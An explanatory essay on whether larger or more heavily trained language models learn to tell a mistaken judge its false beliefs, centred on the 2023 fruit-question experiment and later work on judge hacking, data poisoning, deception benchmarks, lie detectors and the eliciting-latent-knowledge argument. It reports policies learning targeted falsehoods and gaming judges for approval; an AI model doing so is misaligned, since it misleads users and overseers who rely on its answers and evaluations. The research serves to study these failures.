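# Do Larger and More Heavily Trained Language Models Tell a Mistaken Judge More of What It Wrongly Believes?

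## Training a language model against a judge that holds false beliefs

A language model first learns to continue human text. Developers then train it to give the answers people want, relying for much of this second stage on a judge, which is a person or, more often, another model standing in for people. The judge evaluates each answer, and training pushes the model towards the answers the judge prefers. This leads to good answers when the judge is right, but when the judge is consistently wrong about something, training pushes the model just as hard towards answers the judge mistakes for good ones.

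In 2023 Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, working in a summer research programme on AI safety, trained models of several sizes against a judge that they had deliberately given false beliefs about fruit. They reported that larger models needed fewer wrongly judged questions to learn to answer falsely where the judge was mistaken and truthfully elsewhere. This would be a concern if it held in general, since judges will stay fallible. But the result may simply reflect that larger models know more and learn most things from fewer examples, and the way the group measured the effect could account for some of it. Several of the terms needed to assess these explanations ("lie", "believe", "intend", even "larger") are harder to define than they look.

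### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever turns a situation into an action. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. In the training loop described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the policy answers a prompt from a dataset, the judge gives the answer a single number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the standard setup, each prompt stands alone, so an episode consists of one answer and one score.

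In most commercial training the judge is a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. Hofstätter and colleagues used simpler judges, two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to decide whether an answer to a question about a short passage was true. The accurate judge learned from correct labels, and the mistaken judge learned from data in which the group had flipped the label on every fruit question. The mistaken judge "believes" something false only in the sense that its verdicts on one subject are systematically wrong.

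A developer can use a judge's approval to train the policy in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a set of questions with ready-made answers, discards the answers the judge rates false, and trains the policy to reproduce the rest. (In a common variant, rejection sampling, the policy writes the candidate answers itself, often ten to thirty per prompt, and the judge picks the best.) In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, and the reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is true. The policy can therefore learn a false answer from the ready-made set under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning it must first happen to generate one. In both methods, the judge's beliefs affect the policy only through the judge's scores.

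Reinforcement learning is a strong optimizer, and a judge is never a perfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Lambert describes the usual result, over-optimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then drops. The policy gets better at earning a score that measures the wrong thing, whereas in ordinary overfitting it memorizes its training examples.

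The standard way to limit how far training moves the policy from the starting model is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, with a coefficient that sets the size of the penalty, so the policy moves only where the judge's reward rises by more than the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the policy near the starting model rather than near the truth, it protects true answers only to the extent that the starting model gave them, and only while the coefficient is high enough.

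### One question, followed through training

Suppose a policy is given a passage stating that apples are round, then asked what shape apples are. With invented probabilities, it initially answers "round" 95% of the time and "square" 5% of the time, while the mistaken judge assigns "round" a 5% chance of being true and "square" a 90% chance. The policy's average reward is then about 0.09. Most of its early answers are "round", which score badly. The occasional "square" scores far above the average, so the optimizer makes that answer more probable. Once the policy answers "square" 95% of the time, its average reward is about 0.86.

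The KL penalty does little to stop this. A reversal from 5% to 95% produces a divergence of about 2.65 nats. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Hofstätter and colleagues used at the start of their reinforcement learning runs, the reversal subtracts 0.13 from the reward and adds 0.77. Supervised fine-tuning produces the same result more simply, because the training set includes the pair containing "square" but not the pair containing "round".

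The next question might come from a passage about a girl who moved to the United States at age eight. The judge is reliable on questions like this, so the true answer earns the reward. A policy that always tells the truth loses reward on apples, and one that always answers falsely loses it here, so the best-scoring policy answers falsely only where the judge is mistaken. How quickly a policy learns to do this may depend on the error share, the proportion of training questions on which the judge is wrong. The 2023 finding is that larger models can learn it with a smaller error share.

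The apple story is a simplification, because flipped labels teach a judge to approve false answers about fruit, not to believe specifically that apples are square. The judge might have approved "triangular" just as readily.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model a judge that rewards an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own best guess. They prove that if the judge makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every "robustly capable" agent ends up giving the answers the judge believes. An agent that answers honestly loses reward wherever the judge errs, so it doesn't get the best available score. "Robustly capable" means optimal under every possible shift in the environment. No real model is, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models get closer to this behavior as they grow.

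### False answers that look alike

Hofstätter and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 against the mistaken judge. The trained model answered that apples are square and, when asked whether it was sure, replied that they definitely were. Quite different processes could have produced the same answers.

The model might simply have made an error by misreading the passage or guessing. If so, rewording the question may well change its answer.

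The model might also believe the falsehood it tells. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Models at the time repeated many of these misconceptions, which they had learned from human writing, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, though still larger models have since reversed that trend. These models had no judge to exploit. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it reports what the agent considers most probable, so a falsehood of this sort can be honest.

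A judge-exploiting falsehood is a false answer that the policy has learned to give because the mistaken judge rates it as true. Training would not have produced it if the judge had been right about apples.

A false statement is a lie if it conflicts with what the model currently believes, however the model came to believe it. A judge-exploiting falsehood is therefore not always a lie. If enough training on "square" led a policy to treat apples as square in everything it did, the policy would be sincerely wrong. Models can also lie without a mistaken judge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put well-known models of the time in situations where a false statement was convenient, and the models contradicted their own beliefs in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases.

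All of this assumes that someone can find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a system believes.

### Three ways to read a belief

Hofstätter and colleagues get around this by defining belief through behaviour, with no claim about what goes on inside the network.

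A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question, such as whether bananas are yellow. If the model was trained against a mistaken judge, its stated belief is poor evidence of any underlying belief, because the training targeted its answers to direct questions.

A model's accepted belief is what its answers show it has taken from its input. Suppose a model reads that John drives to work in a blue car and answers that the car is blue. If the passage is changed to a red car and the model then answers red, it has accepted what it read. Suppose another model answers "red" when the car is blue and "green" when the car is red. It is hard to say what this model believes about the car, but its belief is evidently not what it states. The test is cleaner with a yes-or-no claim. If reversing the passage also reverses the answer, and the answer is false both times, the model is using the passage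 to contradict it, which the group counts as lying. If the answer is the same for both versions, the test gives no result, because the passage made no difference to the behaviour.

For those cases they use revealed belief, which is what a model's choices in a scenario imply. For example, if Jeff's doctor has told him to get more potassium and the model suggests a banana rather than an apple, it reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium. A single choice is weak evidence of a belief unless the model chooses consistently across many scenarios about the same fact. In the group's preliminary tests, models up to the original GPT-3 were no more consistent than chance. Small models may therefore often have no settled belief for a statement to contradict, and if lying increases with size, part of the reason could be that larger models are more likely to have beliefs at all.

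Ren and colleagues instead measure a model's belief by asking about the fact three times in neutral terms. They add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record "no belief" when the answers disagree. This works when the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, because the experimenter can remove it. A policy trained against a mistaken judge has that pressure built into its weights, and a neutral question about apples triggers it.

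### Deception and intention

Deception requires more than lying does. Hofstätter and colleagues adopt a definition in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe.

The apple case fits this less neatly than one might expect. The judge already takes apples to be square, so the answer "square" cannot be what causes that belief. What the policy might bring about is a false belief about itself, namely that it has answered truthfully. (A later user with no prior view about apples could of course be deceived in the ordinary way.)

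*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines "intentionally" without requiring access to an agent's inner life. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still start it if only the car's destruction were guaranteed, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

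We can therefore test whether a model intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome in advance and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to seek emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get the user to medical help.

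For the fruit policy, the matching experiment would guarantee the judge's approval whatever the policy answered, and check whether it then answered "round" instead of "square". Hofstätter and colleagues did not test for intention. They argue, informally by their own account, that models trained to be rated truthful intend to be rated truthful. An example from Ward and colleagues suggests that this does not necessarily follow. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they later placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the far right. Although it had been rewarded for collecting coins, the behavioural test showed that it did not intend to get the coin. A policy rewarded for the judge's approval could likewise have learned only a habit of answering fruit questions falsely.

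The test can mislead because changing a prompt rarely changes only one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The extra sentence more likely alerted the model to what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A naive reading of the test would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A fruit policy might also be unable to use a promise about a judge that its prompts had never mentioned.

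A count of false answers leaves most of this untested. It can show that a policy's answers are false, to the extent that the accurate judge is reliable, and comparing fruit with other subjects can show that the false answers occur where the mistaken judge errs. Neither shows whether the policy disbelieves its answers, whether anyone comes to hold a false belief because of them, or whether the policy gave them to win approval. Hofstätter and colleagues counted false answers for every model they trained but examined beliefs only through individual examples, so the size trend they measured is a trend in false answers.

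### Policy size and optimization strength

"Larger" usually refers to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Ren and colleagues instead ranked 27 models by training compute, which also reflects how much text a model has learned from. Models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60), so accuracy should not be used as a stand-in for honesty. Comparisons by either measure of size are hard to interpret because models rarely differ in size alone. A larger model from a different developer has also been trained on different text and gone through different post-training.

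Optimization strength, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards the judge's approval, can also grow. The simplest measure is the number of training steps. Another is the coefficient of the KL penalty, where a lower coefficient means stronger optimization. A third is the KL divergence the policy has reached, which is close to current usage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines optimization effort as a KL budget, a cap on how far the policy may move from its reference model.

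Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that divergence is a good measure within one training method but a bad one across methods. Drawing a thousand answers and keeping the one the judge likes best moves a policy only about 6 nats from its starting point, whereas reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for a comparable gain. They suggest the judge's own score as another possible measure. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Targeted falsehoods seem to be such a change. If fruit questions make up a quarter of the prompts and the policy changes nothing else, the 2.65 nats from the apple example averages less than 0.7 across all prompts, compared with the target of 6 that Hofstätter and colleagues set for their runs.

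Model size and optimization strength are easy to confuse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), on methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model, treats a small model and a small KL budget as two ways of limiting capacity. Lambert notes that larger policies have more room to raise their reward while staying close to the starting model. Two policies of different sizes can therefore train for the same number of steps with the same KL penalty and still undergo quite different amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues controlled for this by holding the reward model fixed and comparing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters at matched KL divergence, but the fruit experiment had no such control.

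## The fruit-question experiment and the trend it reported

In November 2023 Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues published the fruit experiment in *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They varied which language model served as the policy and what share of its training questions the judge got wrong. The claim that larger models need fewer of a judge's mistakes in training comes from comparing policies across these two variables.

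### Fruit questions among ordinary ones

The ordinary questions came from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each item has a short passage, a question about it, a candidate answer and a label marking the answer as right or wrong. To save computing power, the group used abridged passages and dropped any longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The abridging made some questions unanswerable. For example, one passage describes the shadow that Allan's pen casts across a page by lantern light, and the question asks which side of the paper he holds the pen on. A policy can only guess, and a wrong guess would count as a falsehood. The group therefore used GPT-3.5 to screen out unanswerable questions, and used GPT-4 when GPT-3.5 gave no clear answer.

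GPT-4 wrote the fruit questions. Each prompt gave it five MultiRC items as examples and asked for either true answers or false ones. In a typical item, the passage places cherries in the rose family along with almonds, peaches and apricots, and the question asks which plant family the cherry tree belongs to. The researchers chose fruit partly because training text is mostly accurate about it, so a false answer after training is unlikely to be a misconception the model already had. MultiRC also contains almost no fruit questions, which let the researchers control how many the policy saw.

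After training several policies, the group noticed that many fruit questions were near-copies of one another, so the policies had already seen questions very similar to some of the test questions. They wrote new fruit questions that did not occur in the training set, had GPT-4 expand these into full items, and reran the evaluation. One team member then checked 100 new items with true answers and 100 with false ones. The labels were correct for 95% of the true-answer items and 98% of the false-answer items, but the passage unambiguously answered the question in only 83% of the false-answer items, compared with 96% of the true-answer items. The group did not change the training set, so each error share was based on fewer distinct fruit facts than fruit questions.

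### The judges and the policies

Both judges were copies of Llama 2 7B that differed only in their fruit labels. The smallest policy was GPT-Neo 350M, from a family of open models by the research group EleutherAI. The next were GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, followed by Llama 2 7B (the judges' starting model) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published.

The group trained policies at error shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Fruit was the only subject with flipped labels, so the error share is the proportion of fruit questions. Because the training set stayed at about 2,600 items, each added fruit question replaced an ordinary one. At an error share of 25%, a reinforcement learning run had about 670 fruit questions and 2,010 ordinary ones. At 75% these numbers were reversed, and at 100% there were no ordinary questions.

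Reinforcement learning used only the passages and questions, of which there were 2,679 distinct pairs. The supervised datasets also included answers, and ranged from 2,374 items at an error share of 0% to 2,680 at 100%.

Hofstätter and colleagues describe both methods only for the open models, whose weights they could download and modify. Outsiders could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI's 2023 launch notice, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, offers supervised fine-tuning and does not mention reinforcement learning. The GPT-3.5 results therefore appear to come from supervised fine-tuning. The post's clearest size contrast is between GPT-3.5 and a GPT-Neo model trained with reinforcement learning, so the two models appear to differ in training method as well as size.

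### What each judge measures

The test set had about 2,800 questions, half of them about fruit, and both judges rated every policy's answers. The accurate judge's ratings gave each policy's truthfulness, while the mistaken judge's gave its evaluated truthfulness, which the group used as a stand-in for how truthful the policy would seem to a person with the same blind spot.

The targeting score relies on the accurate judge alone. It is the rate of false answers on fruit questions minus the rate of false answers on all other questions. (The group's caption could also mean that both counts are shares of the whole test set, which would halve every score without changing the ranking.)

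Evaluated truthfulness and the targeting score are more closely related than they look. Let F be the rate of false answers on fruit and O the rate on other topics. Suppose that the accurate judge is always right, and that the mistaken judge is wrong on all the fruit questions and on nothing else. The mistaken judge then approves a fraction F of the fruit answers and a fraction 1 − O of the rest. Each kind of question makes up half of the test set, so evaluated truthfulness is (F + 1 − O)/2. That is one half plus half the targeting score. Some invented policies show how this works:

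| Policy | False on fruit | False elsewhere | Truthfulness | Evaluated truthfulness | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Always false | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| False only about fruit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100 points |
| Mostly false about fruit, sometimes elsewhere | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 60 points |

If larger policies do better on both measures, that is close to one finding measured twice. But the real judges were less reliable than the ones in this calculation, so the two measures could differ somewhat in practice.

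The group also plotted evaluated truthfulness against truthfulness, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. They read a point above the line as a policy that the mistaken judge overrates, which is correct but easy to over-interpret. With the same idealized judges, evaluated truthfulness exceeds truthfulness by F − ½, so a policy is above the line whenever it answers more than half of the fruit questions falsely, even if it also answers everything else falsely.

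### The reported trend

Larger policies had higher targeting scores. The score changed little between error shares of 25, 50 and 75% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, but much more for the smaller policies. Evaluated truthfulness followed the same pattern. GPT-Neo 2.7B, trained with reinforcement learning, did much better at 75% than at 25%, while GPT-3.5 did about equally well at all three. From these comparisons, the group concluded that larger models need fewer evaluation errors.

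That conclusion is about a threshold, which the experiment didn't locate for the larger models. The lowest error share tested above zero was 25%, and GPT-3.5 had already levelled off there, so its threshold could be 20% or 1%. The results do show that errors on a quarter of the training questions were enough for GPT-3.5 to get near its best score, but not enough for GPT-Neo 2.7B. A developer would probably notice if their judge was wrong about a quarter of all training questions, so the error shares that matter most in practice are below the lowest nonzero share tested.

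For all the policies, evaluated truthfulness tended to peak at an error share of 50 or 75% and then drop at 100%, because policies trained only on fruit had learned to answer falsely about everything. When trained at 100% and prompted without worked examples, Llama 2 7B had a reported truthfulness of 14.83% and GPT-3.5 had 13.32%. If these figures cover the whole test set, at most 30% of Llama's answers on other topics can have been true, even if all its fruit answers were false. For GPT-3.5 the limit is 27%. The two models' scores are close, so whatever advantage GPT-3.5 had over smaller models in targeting its falsehoods, it was no better than Llama at limiting them to fruit when training gave it no reason to.

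### Why the scores rise and then fall

When the error share is 0, the training data contains no fruit questions. The policy learns to answer truthfully and still does so on the test's fruit questions, where the mistaken judge marks truthful answers as wrong. Its evaluated truthfulness should be near 50%.

At 100% there are two rules that fit the training data equally well: "answer falsely about fruit" and "answer falsely". Only an ordinary question could tell them apart, and there aren't any. The policies evidently learned something close to the broader rule, and later work suggests that this is common. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. They cite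 work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer to reach than the narrow one. (Misaligned responses to open questions are not the same thing as false answers about a passage, so this supports the general mechanism rather than the fruit result itself.)

Between these extremes, the ordinary questions teach the policy to tell falsehoods only about fruit. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported a closer parallel in *Homeopathic Learning* in late 2026. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, which contain no German. With a training set of 30,000 lists, they varied how many came from the German-speaking model and how many were ordinary lists written for other users. The trained copy never answered Michael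 in German when none or all of the lists came from the German-speaking model. When 30% did, it answered him in German 58.7% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a small regression model, and it fits the fruit experiment surprisingly well. The model has two features. One is the task, which for our purposes is answering a question about a passage. The other is a cue, here the fruit. Training can attribute the unusual behaviour to either feature, and a penalty keeps the result close to the starting model. The penalty acts like a set of extra examples without the unusual behaviour: *a* of them contain only the task, and *c* contain only the cue. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because the cue is a small part of the prompt and is therefore harder to attach behaviour to. If *n* is the number of fruit questions and *m* the number of ordinary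 questions in the same format, the part of the behaviour that attaches to the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m)).

In a linear model, the cue's contribution equals the difference between behaviour on fruit questions and behaviour on other questions, so L corresponds to the targeting score. L is small when there are few fruit questions, because c/n is then large, and also when there are no ordinary questions, because c/a is then large.

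Clarke and colleagues illustrate their formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. Putting those values into a training set of 2,680 questions gives the following rates of false answers:

| Error share | False on fruit | False elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 18% | 25 points |
| 50% | 65% | 34% | 31 points |
| 75% | 81% | 54% | 26 points |
| 100% | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The constants were not fitted to the fruit data, so only the shape is meaningful. It matches the data in that the difference peaks in the middle and the falsehoods spread to every topic at 100%. It also explains why the two experiments look so different at 100%. Clarke and colleagues tested their model with ordinary conversation, which does not contain the number task, so behaviour tied to the task never appeared. The fruit policies faced the same task in training and testing, so the behaviour appeared on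 every topic.

The formula puts the peak at (N + a)/2 fruit questions, where N is the size of the training set. This is slightly more than half the set, which may explain why the peaks were at 50 and 75% rather than at 25%. A language model already tends to answer truthfully before this training, so it takes fewer examples to keep it truthful about ordinary topics than to teach it an exception for fruit. The stronger that starting tendency (a larger *a*), the further the peak moves towards a high error share.

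The formula does not reproduce the large gap between GPT-Neo 2.7B at 25% and the same model at 75%. The way reinforcement learning works may account for some of it. According to the group's settings, each round generated 128 answers and used each one four times, in batches of 4. If each round therefore produced 128 updates, a full run of 10,000 updates used about 10,000 answers, or fewer than four per training question. Roughly 2,500 of those answers would have been about fruit at an error share of 25%, and roughly 7,500 at 75%. The policy would therefore have had three times as many chances at 75% to be rewarded for a false answer about fruit.

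A shortage of false answers can't be the full explanation, because small models make more mistakes than large ones and so should, if anything, produce rewarded falsehoods more often. They may instead have been slower to learn which questions the reward for falsehood applied to. GPT-3.5, if its training was supervised, did not have to produce false answers by chance to learn from them. Its targeting score may have changed little with the error share because of its size or because of the training method. Llama 2 7B could help separate these explanations, since it was an open model and its score also changed little, but the group doesn't say in the text which of the two methods that result applies to.

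### What stayed fixed

The post reports only one set of reinforcement learning settings: 10,000 training steps, a starting KL coefficient of 0.05 and a target divergence of 6. It does not compare short runs with long ones or weak penalties with strong ones. A starting coefficient together with a target usually means an adaptive penalty, which rises when the policy has moved further than the target from its starting model and falls when it has moved less. This might have kept policies of different sizes at similar distances from their starting models, but the group did not report those distances, so readers can't check.

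The supervised runs were much shorter, at roughly 740 to 840 updates (five passes through the data in batches of 16). The group evaluated these runs every 100 updates and reported results from the checkpoint with the lowest test loss. That checkpoint could differ between models, so two supervised policies in the same comparison could have had quite different amounts of training. The experiment therefore provides evidence about model size and the error share, but almost none about optimization strength.

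The experiment also can't separate the proportion of wrongly judged questions from their number. The training set was fixed at about 2,600 questions, so a share of 25% always meant around 650 fruit questions. Clarke and colleagues varied the two separately and found that both mattered. With 100,000 ordinary lists in the training set, their 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 lists from the German-speaking model before it learned anything, and the same proportion could work well in a large training set and fail completely in a small one. They also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. Larger models did not need fewer bad examples in that setting, which is some reason to doubt the size trend. However, a planted trigger phrase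 is a much more obvious cue than a topic like fruit, which may be why size made no difference there.

The judge's mistakes were also all on a single, easily recognized topic. Human judges are more likely to be wrong some of the time, on questions with no subject in common, and the experiment does not show how the size trend would look for such mistakes.

### Follow-up work since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the fruit experiment as of December 2026. Hofstätter and colleagues announced that their results would also appear in a paper, and *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023*, an overview of the summer programme, lists that paper as under review. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites a paper with the same title as the one listed in the overview,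 with Ward as first author and no journal or conference given.

Three members of the original team worked on a later paper about beliefs and intentions, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) questioned existing models from several developers and found no clear overall trend with size in how logically coherent the models' stated beliefs were, although larger models within a family did show more consistent intentions to be helpful and harmless. None of the paper's six experiments trained a policy against a mistaken judge.

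In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the closest later test of policy size, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge was another language model, which saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The policies learned to win the judge's approval without getting better at mathematics. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the smaller policy's approval rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

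Wang measured exploitation by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 is the share at the start of training and 1 means that it accepted all of them. Four judges trained policies of both sizes, and late in training the results were:

| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
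| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The larger policy exploited the judge more deeply than the smaller one only when the judge had 7 billion parameters, and that difference disappeared when Wang corrected for errors in the automatic marking. The judge's quality mattered far more. Across all twelve pairings in the study, the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less deeply the policy exploited it (a rank correlation of −0.69).

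This is only weak evidence against a simple rule that larger policies exploit judges more. The two models compared are both small and differ only threefold in size, whereas GPT-Neo 350M and Llama 2 7B differ twentyfold. Wang's judges also made mistakes throughout the subject, so there was no separate set of questions on which the policy had to stay truthful. Wang's study measures how much of a judge's weakness a policy ends up exploiting, while the fruit experiment was about how many mistakes a policy needs to encounter before it can locate the weakness. A policy might locate the weakness quickly without exploiting it more.

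Research on lie detectors has reported the opposite trend with model size. A detector flags answers that look like lies and sends them to careful, expensive reviewers, whose verdicts are then used in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) compares models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the results varied too much to show a trend. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* extends the approach to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter models to 14% in the largest. Such a detector leaves few lies to be rewarded, whereas the judge in the fruit experiment approved false answers on every question it got wrong. Both trends could be real if larger models are quicker to learn whatever their judge rewards.

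## The case that more capable models exploit a judge's mistakes more

The fruit trend is what one would expect from a more general argument about training, which goes roughly like this:

1. A more capable policy more often knows the true answer.
2. A more capable policy is also better at predicting where the judge will be wrong.
3. Wherever the judge is wrong, training rewards the policy for giving the answer the judge believes instead of the true one.
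4. So the more capable a policy is, the more it exploits the judge's mistakes.

The argument is appealing because it assumes little. It doesn't require the policy to intend deception, and it allows for a judge that is right almost all of the time. If models improve faster than the people and models that judge them, the problem should also get worse, because there will be more questions that the policy can answer more accurately than its judge. The judge can't catch the resulting falsehoods because it believes they are true.

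### Checking the premises

More capable models very likely know more. Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation between training compute and accurate beliefs. But exploiting a judge may not require knowing the truth. If a judge believes that apples are square, a policy can learn to answer "square" without knowing anything about apples. Even when a judge approves false answers in general, as the fruit judge did, a policy can usually win approval by guessing at random, because most guesses at an open-ended question are false. Knowledge matters more on the questions the judge gets right, where only the true answer earns the reward.

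There is little evidence that more capable models are better at finding a judge's weak points. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 write over 10,000 explanations, each defending the wrong verdict on an exam answer. The same four models then judged the answers after reading these explanations. GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But explanations by more capable models overturned fewer correct verdicts (a correlation of −0.87).

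Much of this was because GPT-3.5 refused to argue for the wrong verdict 15.8% of the time, compared with about 5% for the Llama models. When the researchers removed the refusals from a hand-labelled sample, the correlation shrank to −0.46, with an uncertainty of 0.26. So the more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse deceivers. However, the experiment included only four models, and none could learn from the judges' verdicts. The prompt also told each model that the verdict it had to defend was already proven. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive the models were. A more capable policy might still be better at finding a judge's mistakes when it trains against that judge for thousands of steps.

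The premise about rewards is nearly true by definition if the reward is the judge's approval and the judge makes mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues proved a version of it for ideal agents. But developers can also turn a judge's opinions into a reward without using its approval. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other participants' answers, without requiring anyone to decide whether the answer is true. With this method, resistance to deception increased as the capability gap between the models widened, because the scores moved further apart and made deception easier to detect. A weak judge therefore need not reward falsehoods that match its beliefs.

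Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that a more capable policy could exploit its judge more. How much it does so also depends on how its developer trained it and on whether a less capable policy already exploits the judge almost fully. In Wang's study of mathematics judges, a policy with only half a billion parameters got the weakest judge to accept almost all of its wrong answers.

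Comparisons of recent models don't show a consistent relationship with capability either. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, measures how often models deceive with and without an inducement. When induced, more capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding. In long tasks the rates were often close to 100%, which left little room for differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates despite their different capability scores. When induced, Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. How each developer trains its models seems to matter at least as much as capability.

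These are also tests of finished models in situations designed to bring out deception, a limitation *DecepEval* shares with most of the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven evaluations of strategic deception and finds mostly positive results, but rates the overall case only "weakly plausible". Most of the studies told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or strongly guided it towards one, so they do not show whether deception can arise from training alone.

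### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

An older theoretical argument gives a more specific reason to worry about capability. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what a plan would lead to and what the vault's camera would show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions using the predictor's internal computations. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to label, and hope it will also answer honestly in situations they can't follow.

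The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude using only what that person would see. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

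If people label every training example correctly, both reporters fit the data perfectly, so it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. For a policy trained against the fruit judge, every fruit question favours simulating the judge. The human simulator shows that a policy can exploit a judge without consulting the truth, as long as its model of the judge is good enough.

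Why might greater capability favour simulation? The main reason is complexity. To simulate a person, the reporter has to represent how people think, and this is no harder when the predictor is more capable. To translate, it has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, and that may get harder as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, translation is fairly easy. If it represents the world as atoms, or as physical fields, the reporter needs several more steps to get from there to people. Translation could eventually become more complex than simulation, so training that favours simple solutions would produce the simulator. (Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't realistic, and that the physical world is only finitely complex.)

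A capable predictor also needs a good model of people to predict what they will do, and the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. Their argument doesn't depend on it, though, because a reporter could learn to simulate people on its own.

Some of their other points support the opposite conclusion. The direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator must also work through a person's reasoning. This difference in computation might grow with the size of the AI, so penalising computation could favour honesty in larger models. But simulation may take little computation if the training questions are easy for people.

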